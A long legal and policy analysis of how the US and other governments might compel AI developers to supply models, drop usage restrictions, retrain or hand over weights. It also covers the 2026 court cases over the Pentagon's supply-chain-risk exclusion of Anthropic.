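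A contractual promise is weaker when another company stands between the developer and the user. The Pentagon used Claude through partner platforms, and those partners were the ones that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic had to rely on a contractor to learn what the Pentagon was doing, and that contractor's business depended on keeping the Pentagon happy.

A developer that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to ask, and asking can count against it. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted in the appeals case, the company raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use. Emil Michael, an under secretary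 at the department, nonetheless wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Bot Mutiny reports that this was one of the department's stated reasons for excluding the company.

Exceptions to a rule can cause similar trouble. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either prohibition. The department described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Anthropic could have avoided some of that conflict by agreeing in advance to exceptions for situations that leave no time for a call, such as defence against incoming missiles.

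A licence for open weights is weaker still. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the army had used one of the models to build a military tool. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not disable the researchers' copy. Days later, it exempted US national security agencies and their contractors from the prohibition.

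### How developers have loosened their own rules

Meta and other developers have changed their policies without any legal order. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons, and said it wanted to allow work such as cybersecurity for the US military. Just over two years later, it signed a contract that allowed all lawful uses, which for an armed force can include using weapons.

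Google's change took longer. In 2018 an employee revolt ended its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it replaced both promises in its published principles with a commitment to "appropriate human oversight", a phrase that reportedly also appears in its April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. According to *Google's Gemini AI cleared for classified Pentagon operations*, more than 600 employees signed a letter against that agreement. Google went ahead with it anyway.

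Google still refuses some military work. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* cites a Bloomberg report that the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms in February 2026, after an internal ethics review. A developer can refuse to build something without anyone else's cooperation, but its refusal does not stop the Pentagon from using a general-purpose model it already has to help build the same thing.

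Anthropic has also made large concessions. Besides allowing offensive cyber operations, it agreed during the negotiations to drop most of its remaining restrictions on the Pentagon and insisted on only the two it considered essential. Its commercial policy stayed stricter, so it loosened restrictions for the customer with the greatest power to do harm. Anthropic would argue, with some justification, that a defence ministry has legitimate uses for tools that nobody else should have.

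Developers sometimes tighten their terms too, as OpenAI did with its surveillance clause. But a company can rewrite a policy it wrote alone, and competition for government contracts gives it a reason to. A law prohibiting the same uses would bind every supplier and the Pentagon. In April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing such a law for military AI.

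## Legal powers to compel a developer

A government that cannot persuade a developer to drop its restrictions may look for a law that forces the developer to do so. Compelled access means access obtained by legal order instead of agreement. In the United States, officials have to rely mostly on old laws written for steel mills, telephones and patents. How well those laws fit depends on which of five things the government wants.

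| Demand | Most likely legal basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the government before other customers | Defense Production Act, priorities power | Very little |
| Sell the model without usage restrictions | Defense Production Act, compelled-contract and allocation powers | The restrictions may be part of the product |
| Retrain the model so that it refuses less | The same powers | The act does not clearly cover new products |
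| Hand over the weights | The allocation power | The act has no clear power to take property |
| Keep a discovery secret | Invention Secrecy Act or export controls | Narrow coverage and free speech |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defence. President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers in an executive order, since rescinded, that made AI companies report on their training, safety tests and model weights. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that this precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that the act does not cover AI at all. But reporting is a much lighter duty than supplying a model, and the power to require supply comes from a different part of the act, Title I.

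### Serving the government first

The main provision of Title I of the Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4511, lets the president give a contract priority over a company's other work if the president considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Agencies routinely use this power by attaching a priority rating to their orders. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* cites a government count of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or nearly 1,000 a day.

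Suppose a developer has enough chips to run 10,000 AI agents and has promised all of them to commercial customers. The Pentagon then places a rated order for 2,000. The developer has to serve the Pentagon first, which leaves 8,000 for everyone else. Customers whose orders are delayed cannot win damages, because the act protects companies that comply with it.

The priorities power solves a shortage of computing capacity, like the one the White House cited when it opposed wider access to Mythos. It doesn't lift a developer's prohibitions, so the Pentagon would still get the same model on the same terms, including the usage policy.

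### Selling without usage restrictions

Two broad powers in § 4511 of the Defense Production Act might let the president compel a developer. The president can "require acceptance and performance" of priority contracts by anyone capable of carrying them out, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary or appropriate.

The government used these powers during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories, and during the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Courts have therefore had few chances to decide how far it goes.

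If the Pentagon ordered Claude without the two prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, its power to compel Anthropic to comply would depend heavily on whether the order was for an existing product on new terms or for a new product.

The government would argue that Claude Gov without the prohibitions is the same product, with the same weights and abilities. The California court's later finding that the prohibitions were purely contractual supports this argument, because removing them would require no change to the software.

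Anthropic would argue that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it offers Claude to nobody without them. The strength of this argument probably depends on how it supplies the model. Anthropic cannot see Claude Gov after delivering it, so the restrictions there are more like a car hire company's ban on off-road driving, which could be lifted without changing the car. Every use of a hosted model runs through the developer's own computers and filters, so lifting the restrictions would be closer to making the developer provide a different service.

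A federal regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c), gives developers some grounds to refuse an order. By default, a company may reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". It may also reject one if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", as long as it does not discriminate among customers. The government could reply that Anthropic had already dropped most of its other restrictions for the Pentagon, so its terms were negotiable. Anthropic could answer that it had never dropped the two restrictions in dispute.

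The Commerce Department, which runs the system, can still direct a company to accept the order, so the regulation protects a developer only if Commerce does not intervene.

Commerce can't override the act, and the act's text gives developers two more arguments. First, the power to make a company accept a contract exists "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests that Congress wanted to control the order in which a company serves its customers, not every term of sale. Second, allocation is mainly a remedy for scarcity. The Pentagon could have Claude, though not on the terms it wanted, so Claude was not scarce in the way copper was in 1951.

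This second argument has limits. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists two findings that the president must make under Title I: that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. But the statute requires these findings only for controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so an order to one developer might not need them.

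Charlie Bullock, who has also studied how the act applies to AI, thought neither side's case was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad allocation language arguably favours the government. That seems right for a delivered model like Claude Gov, but much less certain for a hosted one.

### Retraining the model

Removing two clauses from a contract would not change how Claude answers. If the model itself refused a lawful task, the Pentagon might want Anthropic to retrain it. Rozenshtein thinks the government would find it harder to defend forcing the company to do so, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product.

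Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe the act lets them force companies to accept contracts for things they don't normally make. Baker objects that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted that. The major questions doctrine supports his objection. Under it, US courts look for clear authorisation from Congress before reading an ambiguous law as granting a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

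The government has reasonable replies. The act's purpose is to direct industry, so Congress clearly authorised some compulsion. The act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, which could cover retraining a model. Justice Brett Kavanaugh also wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine in national security or foreign policy cases.

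Anthropic could also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. If deciding how a model answers is an editorial choice, an order to train out its reluctance might be compelled speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation, such as choosing which posts to show people, is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that principle extends. This argument seems weaker for a model on a classified network, where few people would see the answers and nobody would mistake them for Anthropic's opinions. It seems weaker still against an order that only removes contract terms.

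The closest precedents involve Apple. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered the company to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The phone might have erased its data after ten wrong guesses. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. Apple objected that the government was forcing it to build a weaker version of its own product. The day before the hearing, the government said an outside party had shown it a possible way to unlock the phone. A week later it had the data and dropped the demand, so no higher court ruled on the order.

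In a New York drug case, another magistrate judge refused a similar request, concluding that the government was asking the court to "give it authority that ...". He refused even though Apple could already extract data from that phone, which ran older software, and would not have had to invent anything.

The All Writs Act only fills gaps in powers courts already have. It might help the FBI carry out a search warrant for a suspect's conversations with Claude, but it would not get the Pentagon a model for general use. The Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel companies, so Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger case against an AI developer than it had against Apple. Judges might still hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

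The government would also need people to do the work. The priorities power excludes employment contracts, so the president could order Anthropic to retrain Claude but could not order any particular researcher to stay and do it.

The government might do better to ask for a version that already exists, such as one of the helpful-only models Anthropic uses in its own tests. Anthropic could not easily call that a new product. But § 700.13(c) also lets a company refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. This exception could also cover the powerful unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, again unless Commerce directs otherwise.

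### Handing over the weights

If the Pentagon had the weights and the right to alter them, it could retrain the model itself and would need Anthropic's cooperation much less. The Defense Production Act defines "materials" to include products, items of supply and related technical information, so the government could argue that weights are a material it may allocate.

That argument would be strongest against a developer that already delivers weights to customers. Another copy of Claude Gov, for example, looks like an existing product, though the right to retrain it might not be part of what Anthropic sells. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, so it could argue that it does not supply frontier weights.

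The act's history also counts against the government. The original Title II allowed the president to requisition property in return for compensation, but Congress let it expire in 1953. A court might well doubt that Title I contains a power that Congress granted separately and then let lapse.

A president cannot easily act without such a law. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Title II was still in force, but the administration considered its procedure too slow and relied on the president's general powers. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the seizure was unlawful because Congress had not authorised it. In a concurring opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised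 an action and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress.

*Youngstown* would therefore be a serious obstacle to an order for weights that rested only on the president's responsibility for national defence. It does not stop an order that a statute authorises, so the government would still have to show that Title I authorises the order.

The government would probably also have to pay the developer. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. The two sides could disagree widely on the amount. A developer might point to the billions of dollars its model earns, while the government would answer that it had taken one copy and left the company free to sell the rest.

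Under another law, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, a patent owner whose invention the government uses without permission can sue for compensation but cannot get a court to stop the use. A similar rule applies to copyright. The law could help a government that already had the weights keep using them, but it provides no power to make a developer hand them over. It also does not cover trade secrets, which are probably the main legal protection for weights.

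Timing matters more when the government demands weights than it does for the other demands. Rozenshtein, following Bullock, expects that a developer faced with a formal order would comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which the court can grant within days. Refusing outright is risky because a wilful violation of Title I can bring up to a year in prison as well as a fine.

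Complying under protest works fairly well for contract terms. If the developer wins, its restrictions apply again, though the court cannot undo what the Pentagon did in the meantime. The same approach could be useless for model weights, because a judge who later ordered the government to delete them could not easily check that every copy was gone. The developer would need to go to court before it handed over the weights.

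### Whether the act is still in force

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. Those provisions were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but section 2004 of a stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended them to 11 December 2026 without changing the president's powers. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the House cleared the law by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September and that the president signed it the next day.

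The administration has used the Defense Production Act since the original deadline. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported in October that the president had formally determined that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defence.

On 8 December, the act was three days from expiring. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a proposal dated that day, would extend general government funding to 19 March 2027. This extension would not by itself renew the act, because the September law set the act's expiry date in a separate division. Congress would have to renew the act elsewhere in that bill or in another one.

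Congress let most of the Defense Production Act expire on 30 September 2025, then revived it in a stopgap law signed on 12 November (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026*, 2025). The annual defence law, passed that December, moved the act's expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

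A lapse would give developers only limited protection. Haynes Boone explained that during the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts, but existing ones remained binding. Agencies could arguably still place new rated orders under umbrella contracts that already had a rating. If the Pentagon signed a rated contract with a developer on 10 December and the act lapsed the next day, the developer would still have to perform it.

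A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would change the act more substantially by limiting Title I to addressing a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. At present, the president only has to consider a priority order necessary or appropriate for national defence. The bill would also extend the act to 30 September 2031.

A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April. In June, the bill's supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). But the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August.

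H.R. 7688 would give a developer clearer grounds to challenge an order, because the government would have to connect the order to a particular emergency. The protection would be modest, since the president could declare a national emergency about AI.

### Keeping a discovery secret

Governments sometimes want a developer to keep what it knows secret. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 are an obvious example, but the US law whose name suggests it would apply hardly covers them.

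Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office orders a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that publishing it would harm national security. An order normally lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. An applicant who breaks it may lose the patent and face up to two years in prison, though one who obeys can claim compensation. Roughly 6,000 orders are in force.

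The government has used the act against cryptographers. In 1978 it issued an order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. It withdrew the order within months, after public protest.

A company can avoid this system by not applying for a patent. US law does not allow patents on mathematical results as such, and a company that has found an attack on a widely used cipher has little reason to seek one. It can instead tell the owners of affected systems, or say nothing.

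A much broader law, the Atomic Energy Act, restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a secret document. No comparable law covers cryptography. In March 1979 the government used the Act to get a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case in September, after a newspaper had published similar information. The episode shows that a secrecy order can do little once someone else has reached the same result.

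Export controls, which the government used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, come closest to filling the gap. But they generally exempt published information, and a ban on publication would raise First Amendment problems. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that requiring a licence to export encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

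The NSA therefore has a good legal reason to ask companies to pause their research rather than order them to. The security clearances it was reportedly considering would strengthen its legal position, because people with clearances sign agreements not to reveal classified information, and courts have enforced those agreements. If the companies also did the work under a government contract, the government could classify the results.

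### China's National Intelligence Law

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the Chinese state does not need to compel Moonshot to hand it over. The state's legal powers matter more for unreleased models, training methods and customers' data.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. They must also protect any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help. Under Article 28, people who obstruct the agencies' work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime.

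American officials have often described Article 7 as a duty to hand over anything Chinese intelligence wants. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, rejected this reading. In 2018 it gave US regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that Chinese law did not let the state force equipment makers to install back doors. The law's text partly supports a narrower reading, because it requires intelligence agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights, and it does not define how much "support" a company owes.

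Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, was unconvinced by Huawei's opinion. In his view, what matters is whether a company could refuse the authorities in practice, and Chinese companies have no independent court to protect them if they do. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, thinks critics exaggerate what Article 7 requires, but doubts that the state's influence over companies depends on that article.

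Clarke and Daum disagree less than they seem to. A Chinese developer could ban surveillance in its terms of service, but the wording of Article 7 is unlikely to decide whether the ban would stop the security services. The company would have nowhere to bring a public case like Anthropic's against the Pentagon.

### Britain's order to Apple

Britain has more detailed legislation. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a government minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help carry out surveillance warrants. The term "telecommunications operator" covers many online services. A notice can require a company to be able to remove encryption it has applied. An independent judicial commissioner must approve each notice, and the company may not reveal that the notice exists without permission.

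*The Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that Britain had served such a notice on Apple the month before. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups so that even Apple cannot read them. The British government reportedly wanted to be able to obtain data from users anywhere in the world.

Later that month Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain, and said existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. It also challenged the government at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal rejected the government's attempt to keep even the existence of the case secret.

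In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new notice in September, this time limited to British users' data.

The British government could similarly use a notice to require an AI developer to keep its users' conversations accessible under a warrant, if its chatbot service counts as a telecommunications operator. The notice would not make the developer sell its model to the Ministry of Defence, and it would not cancel a ban on using the model in autonomous weapons.

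Apple could also withdraw one feature from one foreign country and keep offering it elsewhere, and it had its own government's support. An American developer resisting the US government would have neither advantage.

### Why a threat can be enough

When Rozenshtein wrote, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but had not issued an order. Such a threat can work even if the government would probably lose in court. Baker makes the general point that the "availability of potential authority" is sometimes enough to get a result through consultation.

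A simple calculation shows why. Let V be what the restrictions are worth to the developer. Let L be what a legal fight would cost it even if it won, including legal fees, lost customers and delayed investment. Let f be the chance that the government carries out its threat, and w the chance that it then wins. If the developer concedes, it loses V. If it resists, its expected loss is:

f × (L + w × V)

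Suppose the restrictions are worth $100 million to the developer and a fight would cost it $200 million. The government has a 50% chance of carrying out its threat and, if it does, a 40% chance of winning. Resisting would then cost the developer an average of 0.5 × ($200 million + 0.4 × $100 million), or $120 million. Conceding would cost $100 million, so the developer does better by conceding, even though it would probably win the case.

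If the developer valued the restrictions at $200 million, resisting would cost $140 million on average and would be the better choice. Threats are therefore most effective against developers that care only moderately about their restrictions. They are also more effective when the law is unclear, because a developer certain to win quickly would have a small L and a w of zero.

Carrying out its threat is also risky for the government, because a clear defeat in court would weaken the same threat against every other developer. The government may therefore prefer to avoid a ruling. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 at officials' request suggests that the government may not even need to make a formal threat.

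The government's own statements can undercut its threat to compel a company. To justify compulsion, officials have to present the company's product as important to national defence, which Rozenshtein found hard to reconcile with Hegseth's description of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Hegseth also weakened the case by saying at the February meeting that his department had many other vendors.

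## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to issue Anthropic an order under the Defense Production Act and to exclude the company from defence work as a supply chain risk. He had not issued the order when he carried out the second threat. Anthropic challenged the exclusion in court, winning in California and losing in Washington. The rulings differed partly because the government had used two similar laws with different wording.

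### From negotiation to exclusion

The Pentagon and Anthropic had worked together without much trouble for more than a year. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic had two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department did not treat them as a security risk.

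In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and they exchanged draft contract language. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier if they could not agree.

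On 9 January 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy in his "any lawful use" memorandum, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The same month, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with *The New York Times* on 12 February. By then the press was covering the negotiation closely.

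Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might declare it essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it.

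An army can depend on a supplier it doesn't trust. It ends that dependence if it excludes the supplier, but prolongs it if it forces the supplier to keep working for it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. At 3:47 pm the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that already relied on it six months to stop, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

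A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts. It would also have threatened Anthropic's access to computing power, which it rents partly from Amazon and Google, both Pentagon contractors.

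Within days, civilian agencies began cutting off Claude, including the State Department, the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises mortgage companies.

The formal justification came after the announcement. On Monday 2 March, one business day later, Michael completed a four-page memo setting out the risk. On 3 March Hegseth signed determinations under two laws, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

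The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, or by the beginning of September. The California court dates this order 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals court's opinion dates it 6 March.

More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stayed in effect.

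### Two laws and two courts

Congress passed the older of the two laws, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it worried that the globalisation of the technology industry had exposed the Pentagon to attacks through its suppliers. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes as rarely used.

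| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude the supplier from work on sensitive national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the department's work |
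| Warning to the supplier | The statute does not require any | Required beforehand, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under either law, the official has to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

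Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, for the reason given in the last row of the table. In California it challenged the § 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's announcement. In Washington it asked the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to review the § 4713 exclusion directly, without a trial court ruling first. Neither court can overrule the other, and appeals from the California court go to the Ninth Circuit, a separate court of appeals.

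The two courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, issued a preliminary injunction blocking the measures before her. On 8 April a D.C. Circuit panel declined to suspend the other exclusion while it considered the case, in an order published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

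Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called this a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Lin's earlier injunction still protected Anthropic's civilian business, but the Pentagon could continue to exclude the company under § 4713.

### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin made her injunction permanent on 27 August. She decided the case without a trial because the parties did not dispute the important facts. In her view, the measures were illegal retaliation for speech, denied Anthropic a fair process and went beyond what § 3252 allows.

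To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

Much of the evidence of motive came from officials' own statements. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told the court that punishing a company this way would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Trade associations for government contractors wrote that their members feared similar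 treatment.

The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm. She also cited another government filing, in which officials feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. She reasoned that if this was the real fear, signing the contract would not have removed it, so Anthropic's refusal to sign could not explain the punishment.

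That argument is clever but not conclusive, because an official could reasonably fear secret changes more from a supplier that had just refused a demand than from one that had accepted it. The breadth of the measures is better evidence of retaliation. A fear that Anthropic might tamper with military systems does not explain why a mortgage regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for unrelated work.

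At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government would violate the First Amendment by ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not give a yes-or-no answer.

Anthropic's due process claim rested on the Fifth Amendment, which protects a company when the government damages its reputation and also takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. Unless the matter is urgent, officials must first explain their concerns and let the company respond. Anthropic had no such opportunity before the measures took effect.

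The missing step mattered because Michael's memo contained a basic technical error that Anthropic could have corrected in a letter. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, but the company has no access to copies on the Pentagon's networks. He repeated the claim in a sworn statement on 17 March, then discussed only the risk from model updates in another statement a week later.

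Lin also relied on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. The Pentagon had labelled Hesai, a Chinese technology company, a "Chinese military company" without first giving it proper notice. The appeals court held that Hesai should have had a chance to respond, and Lin saw no reason to give Anthropic less protection.

Lin ruled that § 3252 covers covert acts by an adversary, such as hiding malicious code in a product, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms. She thought treating a stubborn negotiator as a potential saboteur would remove any real limit on the secretary's power.

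The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported his ban on commercial activity between Anthropic and military contractors.

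Lin thought the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael's finding on 2 March that Anthropic was an "unacceptable national security threat" was hard to reconcile with the friendly email he sent two days later. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and news outlets reported that the NSA had begun using the model. The government offered no evidence to explain why it wanted help with sensitive work from a company it suspected of sabotage.

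The government's best reply was that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin instead took the negotiations as a sign that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and then reach a quiet deal. Her explanation fits the sequence of events better than the idea that officials suddenly discovered a sabotage risk, though it also suggests that the Pentagon still wanted Claude badly.

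Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not developed the argument enough. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action, or no action at all. Most importantly for this dispute, she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

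On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. President Trump appointed both. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of the first President Bush, dissented.

At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had already expressed doubt that the court could second-guess Hegseth's judgement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They also suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the exclusion.

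Before the hearing, the court asked both sides to address whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery, a question that Jones Walker identified as central. By then the Pentagon's concern was the training of future versions, which gave it a stronger argument than the one in Michael's memo.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems created a risk covered by the statute. The majority cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users and a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. It said the dispute had left the department uncertain whether the model would perform as needed.

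The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Section 4713 covers a risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product's design so as to deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. In effect, the majority read this to include restrictions that a supplier openly trains into its own product. Anthropic shapes Claude's design through training, which may lead Claude to refuse a task the Pentagon wants done. On this reading, the government does not need to show that the supplier is hostile.

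The text partly supports both readings. Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", which suggests that manipulation need not be malicious. It also wrote "any person" in § 4713, where § 3252 has "an adversary". But courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the words around it, and "sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest that Congress had hostile acts in mind. If every deliberate design choice that prevents a use counts as manipulation, a program that locks an account after five wrong passwords could be a supply chain risk.

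In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He argues that the legislative history shows Congress was worried about a different kind of threat. Judges who think the ordinary meaning of a statute's words should decide the case would give that history less weight.

Henderson disagreed with the majority's view that Anthropic met the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reverses her position, apparently because it omits the word "not".

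The majority rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. This doesn't fully answer Lin's finding that officials were punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the Pentagon, which is different from punishing it for its general views on regulation. But the exclusion under § 4713 was much narrower than the measures Lin had considered, and a contract dispute with the Pentagon more plausibly explains why the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic than why the Treasury did.

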